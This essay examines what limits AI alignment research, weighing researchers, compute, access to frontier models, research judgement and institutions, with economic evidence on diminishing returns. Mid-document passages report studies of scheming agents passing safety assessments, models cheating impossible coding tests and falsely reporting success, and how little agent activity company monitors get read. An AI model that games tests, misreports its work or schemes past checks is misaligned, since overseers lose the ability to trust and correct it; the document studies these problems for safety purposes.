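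Existing budgets for training researchers already cover a good deal of this work. At the same prices, the $60,000 compute budget that comes with a four-month Anthropic fellowship buys 20,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep seven to fourteen GPUs running continuously. A fellow doing half-hour training runs would run out of time to interpret the results long before using up that budget.

The published record makes compute look less scarce than it is. Researchers without chips choose projects that don't need them, as one respondent to the CSET survey said, and experiments that nobody has the compute to run don't lead to papers. Papers that used little compute therefore don't prove that small experiments are enough. They are better evidence that a researcher with little compute can still do useful work, which is a reason to fund more researchers even if large experiments are also going undone.

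### Access to frontier models

A group can have plenty of chips and still be unable to study the model it cares about. Most outsiders use a company's model through an API, which lets them send it text and read the replies. Interpretability researchers need the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to look inside it. To study how training changes a model's behaviour, researchers may also need unfinished versions that the company never sells.

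The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared what seven companies offered safety researchers in July 2025. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI published the weights of their frontier models. Google DeepMind and xAI published weights only for models less advanced than their best. OpenAI let customers fine-tune some models, or train them further, through its API without seeing the weights. Anthropic had recently given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, the same access as an employee.

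Anthropic and OpenAI also gave outside safety researchers API credits, usually around $1,000. At Chen and colleagues' rate of $4 an hour, that pays for about 250 hours of an AI agent's time. It is enough to test a model's responses to a few thousand prompts, but it is less than a twentieth of what each fellow in the next MATS cohort will get for compute. The credits also don't let researchers examine the model's internals.

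For models with published weights, compute is the remaining obstacle, though running a model takes less of it than training one. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, so running it requires about eight H200s. At $3 per chip-hour, those cost $24 an hour, and an Anthropic fellow's budget would cover 2,500 hours. No outside safety group can train such a model from scratch, so only the companies can study how pre-training produces bad behaviour in models of this size.

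Outside researchers need a company's permission to study a closed model, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic experimented on, and more chips don't help them get it. Sharing such a model takes few of the company's own chips, but it creates a security risk, and the company may have to let outsiders publish unflattering results. A compute grant therefore helps a university group that wants to further train an open model it has downloaded, but not a group waiting for access from Anthropic or OpenAI.

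## The case that neither more researchers nor more compute would remove the limit

Neither hiring more researchers nor buying more chips gives anyone permission to study a closed model, and some people think alignment research has deeper limits of the same kind. They think that its main insights have to come one after another, that its incentives draw people to the wrong problems, or that nobody can reliably tell whether its results add up to a safe system. If any of these claims is true, doubling the number of researchers or chips could produce many more papers without bringing the field much closer to its goal.

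### Research leaders who do not stack

Researchers "stack" if four of them can finish a job in about a quarter of the time one would take. The people who lead alignment research may not stack, because each tends to follow their own intuition about the problem in a new direction. The research programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early thinkers, did little to help each other. When John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy took up the problem, they started programmes of their own. A leader with good support staff and one or two like-minded colleagues might work twice as fast, but a second leader would mostly start another programme instead of speeding up the first.

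In the extreme case, every direction would succeed, but only after 30 years of study. A hundred leaders starting today would then finish no sooner than one would.

Some directions surely take longer than others, though, and then having more leaders helps. Suppose the time a direction needs is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 50 years. A single leader would take 30 years on average. With four leaders on separate directions, the first solution would arrive after 18 years on average, and with sixteen, after a little over 12. The first three extra leaders would save 12 years, which is a large gain, but the next twelve would save less than six more.

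The number of research directions matters even more if most of them fail. If each has a 2% chance of working, ten independent directions give an 18% chance that at least one works, and forty give 55%. The field's chance of success roughly triples without faster progress in any single direction.

Critics of the argument also think it sets too high a standard. No complex project finishes in a quarter of the time when its staff quadruples, and a million people could not build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people. Alignment is an ordinary field by that comparison. The evidence that it is worse consists of the impressions of a few researchers, most of them theorists, and some failed attempts to get several leaders to pursue one direction. Those failures may reflect poor management, since a good researcher isn't necessarily good at coordinating other people.

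Trying many approaches at once can't help if nobody can yet see the direction that works. In mathematics and physics, people have often seen it only after a new generation learned from the partial successes and failures of the previous one. By one rule of thumb, demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature for this reason, and alignment is at most about half that age. But that rule is based on how long it takes students to replace their teachers, and it may not hold for a field in which AI agents do much of the work.

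The argument is therefore a good reason to expect steeply diminishing returns from adding leaders in conceptual work. It applies much less to experiments on a well-defined problem, because a manager can divide up that work.

### Selection for visible results

Adding researchers widens the search only if they spread out across different problems. Wen and colleagues' agents did not when they chose their own directions, and Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that people in the field don't either. He thinks most of them choose problems because progress on them is easy.

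Wentworth explains the pattern with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who have just finished computer science degrees and joined a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. He soon gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth believes that Bob hasn't helped with any problem likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. The field still retains people like Bob rather than people like Alice, because results are easier to see than importance is to measure.

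To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose 100 newcomers start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year 20% of the first group and 80% of the second stay with their work. After two years, four people are left on the hard problems and 64 on the easy ones, so 94% of the remaining researchers work on easy problems, even though nobody had to change their mind about which problems matter.

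If four times as many newcomers arrived, 16 would remain on the hard problems instead of four. So selection alone doesn't make extra researchers useless, but it means the field has to recruit 25 people for each one who keeps working on a hard problem. More compute would probably make the imbalance worse, since Bob can use it to get more results and Alice can't.

Wentworth adds a second mechanism, which operates in a single researcher's thinking. Carol, another newcomer, is studying Alice's problem when she realises that a system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to an easier version. Afterwards she justifies the switch, perhaps by telling herself that the easier version is useful progress or that future AIs will deal with the rest. Wentworth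 thinks companies also select convenient views, since a chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI will adopt whichever expert's view of the risk is most compatible with racing.

His remedy is to recruit different people. He thinks newcomers have come mainly from university effective altruism clubs and are mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, while progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill of someone with a physics PhD. He has tried to train people to that level and found no substitute for years of technical study. He also wants the new recruits to form a community largely separate from the present field, so that the field's incentives don't shape them too.

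So Wentworth is describing a shortage of a particular kind of researcher. Money could relieve it if enough physicists were willing to move, though counting a programme's graduates would not show whether the shortage had eased.

He offers no data for any of this. He deliberately assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong things, and he concedes that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. Every science favors work that produces visible results, and this often does no harm, because a problem on which people make progress is frequently a good one to work on. To support his charge, he would need separate evidence that the hard problems are the ones that matter.

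Debate may not be a fair example of wasted effort either. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Irving is now one of four UK AISI researchers who have described a serious gap in it, so at least some people found a hard problem through years of work on a tractable one.

### Research that nobody can grade reliably

However well researchers choose their problems, somebody has to judge whether the results make the next AI system safe to use. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), the UK AISI paper that Irving co-wrote, argues that people may not be able to do this reliably. It examines a plan in which AI agents take over a growing share of alignment research and each generation of agents helps to make the next one safe. It argues that this plan could convince everyone that a dangerous system is safe, even if the agents are not scheming,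 meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

The plan has to produce what they call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate must show a low risk, and it must also be calibrated, so that if it puts the risk at 1%, the risk really is about 1%. Arriving at it involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear scoring rule and on which human judgement is also unreliable. (People can judge some things well without a rule, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, and Bowkis and colleagues are not worried about those.)

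One fuzzy task is deciding what a test result means. Researchers can't give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it does, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can learn from these about the real system. A second fuzzy task is combining many uncertain results into one estimate when the same mistake could affect several of them. A third is choosing which research directions deserve more resources, which is what a funder deciding between researchers and compute has to do.

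Other sciences also depend on fallible judgement and usually recover from their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Psychologists have more trouble correcting their mistakes because their hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, correction may come too late, because a company that trusts a wrong assessment could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

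Griffin (2026) identifies the same gap in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at UK AISI. A capabilities researcher can train a model, see how well it performs and try again, but some alignment questions have no equally safe test. Griffin thinks this could make alignment research slower to automate than the capabilities research it has to keep up with.

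### How ten sound papers can mislead

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, the risk may be much higher than a reader would infer from the number of papers, even if no individual paper contains a mistake.

Passing many tests is much weaker evidence that an agent isn't scheming if the tests might share a wrong assumption. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be scheming or not. An agent that isn't scheming passes every test, and one that is scheming passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer has one chance in 1,024 of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests rest on a wrong assumption that would let a schemer pass every one. After ten passes, the probability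 of scheming is still 9.2%, more than 90 times as high.

| Evidence, all of it favourable | Probability that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10 papers with independent errors | 0.1% |
| 10 papers with one shared assumption | 9.2% |
| 20 papers with one shared assumption | 9.1% |
| 20 papers, two sets of ten with separate assumptions | 1.0% |

Ten more papers of the same kind barely change the estimate, whether more researchers or more compute made them possible, while ten papers that rely on a different assumption reduce it ninefold. A field in this position needs papers with different assumptions more than it needs a larger number of papers. A funder can encourage this variety by supporting groups that distrust each other's methods, but that only works if someone has noticed what the existing papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues expect some shared errors to be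 hard to notice, and groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem related.

### Why automation could make errors harder to catch

All of this could happen with human researchers alone. Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons to expect worse from AI agents.

Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people seldom make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a scheming test's file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. As agents become more capable, their arguments may use concepts that no human can follow, in which case reviewers couldn't find an error even if they looked in the right place. Copies of one model also share the same weights and training data, so a thousand agents may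 all make the same misjudgement where a thousand people would have disagreed.

The volume of research makes each of these problems worse, because reviewers with more to read have less time for each result. More labour or compute could do harm by adding evidence faster than anyone can work out how it fits together.

The paper's evidence that agents produce misleading work comes mostly from tasks on which someone could check. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. On similar tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models of early 2026 misreported their work, but they include only errors that people caught. Nobody has measured how many of the errors that agents or people make in alignment research go undetected, so the claim that agents would do worse is still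 a prediction, though a plausible one.

Researchers are studying two remedies. They could train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't, but checking whether it has would require grading the harder tasks. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, an approach known as scalable oversight, which includes debate. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and existing methods have no good way of combining the answers when their errors are related. Irving and his colleagues identified this gap in the debate method.

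*Automation collapse* reaches the related conclusion that if people validate automated alignment research by testing it, they will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, and it will be much the same work as for a method devised by people. A comment under Griffin's note extends the point to fields that grow by hiring. Somebody eventually has to understand and verify the whole body of alignment work, and hiring another thousand specialists would give that person more to understand. That person may also be unable to explain the work to the government or chief executive who must act on it.

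### Automating the checkable work first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agrees that evaluation is a central difficulty but thinks it can be approached in stages. He sorts research by how people judge it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a theory fits the data, and they have generally done this well in fields such as physics and biology. They have a much weaker record of judging conceptual research, which includes philosophy.

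Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, and it is unusually convenient to do. Researchers can examine a model's internals as well as its behaviour, and they can run experiments quickly on a computer, without waiting for cell cultures to grow. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first, then use large numbers of automated researchers to improve evaluation.

He proposes specific experiments. A developer could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to reproduce those results. If they could, the oversight method would have worked on research they couldn't judge alone. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people catch them. Or they could build a simulated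 society, ask AI forecasters what will happen in it, and run it forward to check the forecasts.

If Carlsmith is right, the limit is real, but money can push it back by paying for the large amounts of research labour and compute this plan would use. Bowkis and colleagues propose some very similar studies, including tests on finished research that a model has never seen, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about how much success on questions with known answers would show about a safety assessment, where the answer becomes known only after the system is in use. Carlsmith admits that his experiments are hardest to run in the areas most like conceptual alignment research, and that even a safety case for the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual.

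Another objection is that normal science also depends on conceptual judgement. Someone has to notice when an analysis lacks a crucial idea, and successful experiments won't necessarily reveal the gap. In a reply to comments on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says that much of alignment is comparable with biology or computer science in this respect, that people have a decent record of judging such work, and that companies have a commercial reason to solve the remaining problems. His reply is persuasive for individual experiments but weaker for the final assessment, because a biologist who misjudges a theory can usually run another experiment, which may not be possible after a mistaken final assessment.

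### How much judgement the work needs

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic, but his *Alignment is not solved* (2026) contains some of the best evidence for the pessimists. His team spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve models' performance on hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. Anthropic is one of the few companies with plenty of both chips and able researchers. A year of work by one team is too little to show that the problem resists effort, but it does show that having plenty of both was not enough.

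Leike thinks the field can get a long way regardless, because researchers have found ways to score much of what they do. In work on weak supervisors, they measure how much of the performance gap between a weak and a strong model a method recovers. For models due for release, they use automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. Anthropic's models improved a great deal by that measure between May and November 2025, often through simple changes to training. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do.

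Where agents lack research taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking, he would let them try many ideas and then filter the results. They could also replicate the most interesting findings many times. He adds that his team spends only a very small fraction of its research time on decisions that require taste.

Judgement could limit research output even if it takes little of researchers' time. If it took 5% of their hours and agents did everything else instantly, output could rise at most twentyfold, and any further increase would depend entirely on judgement. A twentyfold gain would still be enormous, which supports Leike's claim that automating the engineering is worthwhile even if taste never improves.

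Replication has a similar weakness. It exposes results that were due to chance, but copies of a model that share a false assumption will all reproduce the same wrong answer. In the example of the ten papers, a replication would be an eleventh test with the same flaw.

A commenter on Leike's post objected that people can't keep judgement for themselves as a separate stage, because an agent writing code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to report. Errors of judgement can therefore enter anywhere. Leike answered that most of these small decisions don't matter much. He also expects that for a period agents will do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results, which would let people spot shared errors and instruct the agents to avoid them.

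The companies have published some figures on how much agent activity their staff now check. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) compiled such figures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people read roughly one in a million of all records. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of agents' coding work go forward for review.

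These numbers describe monitoring for bad behaviour, not the checking of research conclusions, so they don't refute Leike. A company could read almost none of its agents' activity and still examine every important finding. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still set the broad direction of research and make the major decisions about releasing models. But at these rates, small choices inside an experiment go unread, so Leike's plan depends on few of them mattering, as he believes. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about their own automated researchers. In another version of their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they cite Bowkis and colleagues and say their own results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

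### Institutions as the limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the main obstacle lies in organisations. It holds that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers limit this research more than any lack of intelligence in the models. It opposes what it calls the "big" version of the case for automation, in which alignment research speeds up along with AI capabilities and so keeps pace with the danger. Some forecasters who accept that version expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

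Several cases fit this diagnosis, including OpenAI's refusal to give chips to its Superalignment team and Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond. Faster chips would not shorten that wait, though some of it may occur simply because users have finished work for the day.

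Many of these barriers are shortages of people or decisions about priorities. A funder can train grantmakers, and a chief executive can give the safety team more chips in an afternoon. "Institutional capacity" therefore partly overlaps with labour and compute, but it differs from them in how long it takes to build. If most alignment work had to happen within 6 to 12 months, there would be little time to hire reviewers, agree on standards of evidence and settle who has the authority to stop a release. Organisations would need to have done these things before they seemed necessary.

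Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research is much more hopeful about what effort can achieve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him saying the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He has written that political will for international coordination, together with significant investment in safety work, could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. His estimate combines the two, so it doesn't show how much the investment alone would achieve.

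## How returns fall as a field adds researchers

Even if effort reduces the risk as strongly as Greenblatt thinks, a funder still needs to know how much the next hundred alignment researchers would add compared with the last hundred. Economists and sociologists have studied this in much older and larger fields, such as chip-making and medicine. They mostly find that progress per researcher falls as a field grows, which can happen for two reasons.

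Returns fall for two reasons. The first is that ideas get harder to find. The first people in a field solve its easier problems, and those who come later have to learn more and work longer for each new result. This depends on how much the field has already discovered, so it would happen even if the number of researchers never changed. The second is duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes". People working at the same time pursue the same idea, and only one of them adds anything new. Duplication depends on how many people are working now, so it can start in a field's first week. Managers can reduce it by giving people different problems, but this doesn't replace the easy problems that have already been solved.

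### The idea-production equation

Economists usually describe both effects with one equation:

ΔA = θ · A^φ · S^λ

ΔA is the new knowledge a field produces in a year, and A is the knowledge it already has (not general efficiency, as in the Cobb–Douglas equation). S is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new work. If φ is zero, existing knowledge has no effect, so a constant number of researchers adds the same amount every year. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, as when one group's tools speed up another group's experiments. If φ is negative, they make new ones harder. When φ is exactly one, a constant number of researchers keeps knowledge growing by a constant percentage a year. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) combined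 earlier economic estimates of φ and found an average slightly below one.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures duplication. At λ = 1 there is none, and twice as many researchers produce twice as much.

| λ | Progress with twice the researchers | Progress with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 2 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.6 times | 2.5 times as many |
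| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 4 times as many |

Nobody has estimated λ for alignment. For research across whole economies, estimates average about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 15%. These estimates vary widely, and they tend to be higher when economists measure research by the labour that goes into it.

There is also no reason to expect λ to stay the same as a field grows. In an economic model by Gabrovski, firms choose ideas at random from a limited pool, so they duplicate each other's discoveries more often as more firms enter. Suppose a field has 100 open problems, and each researcher picks one at random and solves it within the year. Two people who pick the same problem still produce only one solution.

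| Researchers | Problems solved | Gain from doubling the researchers | λ that would give the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.90 times | 0.93 |
| 50 | 39 | 1.61 times | 0.68 |
| 100 | 63 | 1.37 times | 0.45 |
| 200 | 87 | 1.13 times | 0.18 |

Ten researchers would duplicate almost none of each other's work, but once the field has 200, hiring more adds little. Returns depend on the number of researchers per open problem, so a large field with many problems can have better returns than a small field with few. If someone gave each of 100 researchers a different problem, they would solve all 100 problems, instead of the 63 they would solve by choosing at random. Researchers can do worse than random choice if most of them prefer the same few problems, as Wen and colleagues' AI agents did when they picked their own directions.

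Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, making the same progress sooner takes more total researcher time. At λ = 0.5, 100 researchers make as much progress in one year as 25 make in two, so the faster project uses 100 researcher-years instead of 50.

### Evidence from chips, crops and medicine

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat growth as the product of two numbers:

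growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. The number of researchers is usually calculated as a field's research spending divided by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. If a growing field has to hire less able people and pays them less, this method gives them less weight.

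The main case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 1971 to 2014 this number grew by a steady 35% a year, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 contributed an eighteenth as much percentage growth as one in 1971. The estimated fall in productivity is eightfold with a narrower count of companies' research spending and 26-fold with a broader one.

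| What researchers tried to improve | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, counting seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
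| Cotton yields, counting crop protection too | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Years of life saved from breast cancer, counting clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | fell 23-fold |

The pattern has exceptions besides cotton. Research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas may get easier to find for a while before they get harder. Among listed American companies, research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, but it rose at 22% of the 1,712 firms whose sales Bloom and colleagues could follow across two decades.

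These figures mix the two effects, because the number of researchers rose while knowledge accumulated. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main results, which attributes none of the fall to duplication. When they repeated the calculations with λ = 0.75, the 18-fold fall for chips became about ninefold, and one measure of cancer research switched from a slight fall to a slight rise. If λ is near 0.75, duplication accounts for part of the decline but far from all of it. Bloom and colleagues also expect duplication to be worse when a field doubles its research in a single year than when it grows gradually.

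Extra researchers can be worth paying for even when research productivity falls steeply. Among the cases Bloom and colleagues could compare, chips were one of those where ideas had the weakest tendency to get harder to find. Their results imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips, compared with −2.4 for the US economy. Productivity in chip research fell so far because research effort grew so quickly. Companies kept paying for more research because better chips were worth the cost, and the same could be true of alignment.

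### Whether constant percentage growth is the right yardstick

The most common objection to these results is that nobody should have expected a constant number of researchers to sustain constant percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that 25 doublings have made chips about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. The next doubling will add 32 million times as much as the first did, so unsurprisingly it takes more people. By Bloom and colleagues' own figures, each researcher in 2014 added over 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip per year as a researcher in 1971. They concede that their paper might be more accurately titled "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

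In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the economics writer Matt Clancy illustrates the objection with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. Their number of recipes grows by 10% a year when they have ten and by 1% when they have a hundred, although inventing a recipe is as easy as ever. Clancy replies that researchers' equipment improves as the economy grows, which under fairly standard assumptions should let a constant number of researchers sustain constant percentage growth. He adds that people have come to expect percentage growth, so they care about what it takes to sustain it.

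A stronger reply is that the objection rules out the chip example but leaves most of the evidence from crops and medicine in place. Corn yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so measuring progress in bushels instead of percentages would offset no more than about a factor of two, and the 52-fold fall in productivity would still be about 26-fold. For new drugs and years of life saved, Bloom and colleagues already used absolute numbers, and productivity still fell.

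They may also have measured output too narrowly. Crop scientists have worked on resistance to pests and drought as well as on yields, and chip designers also care about energy use. But Clancy calculates that this would explain the corn figures only if the share of research aimed at yields had fallen by 83% to 95%, which he finds hard to believe.

The blog Nintil rechecked the chip data, counting only the manufacturer TSMC and the companies that supply chip-making equipment, and still found that the effective number of researchers rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. But Intel accounted for a large part of the industry's spending. Its research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 and that of its rival AMD only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's chips improved much more in speed from 2016 to 2020. AMD benefits from having TSMC make its chips, but some of the apparent decline in returns may still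 come from how Intel organised its research.

Two later studies question whether ideas have become harder to find at all. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms for 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, but firms with a given number of patents grew more slowly than before. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, counted research equipment separately from research labour and found that the productivity of research labour had risen by about 1% a year. Patent counts, like paper counts, don't measure how much each idea is worth. Alignment could follow the pattern Fort and colleagues describe, with each researcher producing as many papers as ever but each paper doing less to make AI safe.

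The right way to measure progress in alignment depends on what the field has to achieve. If it needs a fixed list of solutions, the right measure is the absolute amount that researchers add each year. But if every generation of models creates new problems, alignment has to keep up with companies whose spending and computing power grow exponentially. Percentage growth is then the better measure, and Bloom and colleagues' results are more worrying.

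The closest case to alignment is machine learning. Clancy describes a 2020 master's thesis in which Besiroglu compared the number of people publishing on different machine-learning topics with progress on standard benchmarks. In computer vision, the number of researchers had grown about tenfold, but the rate of progress had not increased. Results for language processing and machine learning on graphs were similar. The thesis predates most of the progress in large language models, and some slowdown was inevitable because accuracy on a benchmark can't rise above 100%. The thesis suggests that returns fall in machine learning too, but it provides little evidence of how quickly they fall in alignment.

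### Crowded fields and their central papers

Chu and Evans (2021) argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that good ideas often go unnoticed in crowded fields. They analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects.

They propose two mechanisms. First, when there are too many papers to read properly, readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know. Authors then present their work as an extension of famous papers, which collect still more citations, and a paper that fits no familiar category is less likely to be published or read. Second, new ideas compete with each other. When sand falls on a pile one grain at a time, a single grain can eventually start an avalanche across the whole pile, but when it falls quickly, many small avalanches interrupt each other and none spreads far.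 Similarly, a paper needs time to spread from one group of readers to the next, and it spreads less far when many others appear at once.

Their figures compare years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share of citations going to the less-cited half of papers fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

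Chu and Evans used the disruption index to measure how far a paper changed its field's direction. The index is positive if later papers that cite the work mostly don't cite its predecessors, and negative if they mostly cite both.

| Across all subjects | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a positive disruption index | 49% | 27% | 13% |
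| New papers that reach the most disruptive 5% of all papers | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | not given | 0.74 |

New papers that did reach the top 0.1% also got there faster in larger fields, typically taking nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year but less than a year in one with 100,000. This suggests that a paper in a very large field either becomes famous at once or never does. In electrical engineering, the same authors cited the most famous papers more often as the field grew, so the change was not simply due to newcomers with worse reading habits.

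These results are hard to interpret because large fields also tend to be old. A young field may try many directions before it finds a productive one, then grow because that direction works. Chu and Evans acknowledge in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule this out directly. When they controlled for year and subject, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did. At that rate, going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would raise the correlation by 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the table's simple comparison, so size still seems to matter, but much less than the table suggests.

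A stable list of famous papers also doesn't prove that a field has stopped advancing. Chu and Evans acknowledge that few people would call molecular biology stagnant, yet its most-cited paper, a 1976 paper on measuring small amounts of protein, has held first place every year since 1982.

Other researchers dispute whether citations are becoming more concentrated. *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) found that inequality between papers fell by 5% to 8% from 1980 to 2020, even as science grew enormously. The main reason was that fewer papers went uncited. The share of papers still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. With uncited papers excluded, inequality instead rose by 4% to 7% under one of the study's two methods. *The decline in the concentration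 of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) had also found citations spreading across more papers since about 1990.

Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, found the opposite using a different database. Inequality rose in every discipline they examined, and the list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year. In their simulation, authors find some papers by chance and others because they are already popular. Rapid growth in the number of papers was enough to make old papers more dominant, even without bad incentives or recommendation algorithms. Growth could therefore have caused the observed pattern, though the simulation doesn't prove that it did.

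The dispute is mostly about how evenly citations are spread across papers. Kozlowski and colleagues did not test whether the same papers stay at the top or whether new ones change a field's direction. Chu and Evans' findings on those two questions matter more to their argument. More papers now get some attention, which is good for the average researcher, but fewer of them may change what everyone else works on.

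### Where alignment stands on these curves

Returns in alignment research are likely still high. The field had only about 300 researchers in 2023 by Aschenbrenner's estimate, and even after several years of growth it is probably near the small end of the range that Chu and Evans studied, where about half of new papers disrupt earlier work. There also seem to be many more open problems than researchers, and Wen and colleagues' agents succeeded in unpromising directions, which suggests that some easy problems remain. If the field has only ten researchers for every hundred problems, as in the first row of the earlier example, doubling its size would nearly double its output.

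Alignment may also benefit from being a young field. Cancer research became more productive for about a decade before its productivity fell, and alignment researchers have only recently had capable models to experiment on. Better tools could make the problems of the next few years easier than those of the last few.

The case for low returns starts from the fact that most alignment researchers work within machine learning, using its methods and presenting at its conferences. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans' data, and a new alignment idea has to compete for attention with that whole literature. A small field inside a very large one may therefore suffer from crowding long before it is large.

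Researchers may also be crowding into a small part of the available work. If Wentworth is right that most of them choose problems on which progress is easy, the number of open problems matters less than the number that researchers choose to work on. In the example with 100 open problems, 50 researchers solve 39, and 50 more raise the total to 63. If they all choose from the same ten problems, the first 50 solve nearly all ten and the next 50 add almost nothing.

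The field is also growing quickly, by 25% a year on Kidd's figures, and Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be worst when growth is rapid. New researchers mostly learn from existing ones, so they are likely to start on similar problems. A plan to do most alignment work within 6 to 12 months would have an extreme version of this duplication problem, especially if copies of one model did the extra work.

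Adding researchers to alignment probably still brings high returns for work that can be divided into distinct problems, provided that the new people go to neglected ones. Returns are likely to be much lower for people who join the most popular research programmes. Funders can encourage work on neglected problems by paying for unpopular directions, or by supporting small teams if such teams do open more new directions than large ones.

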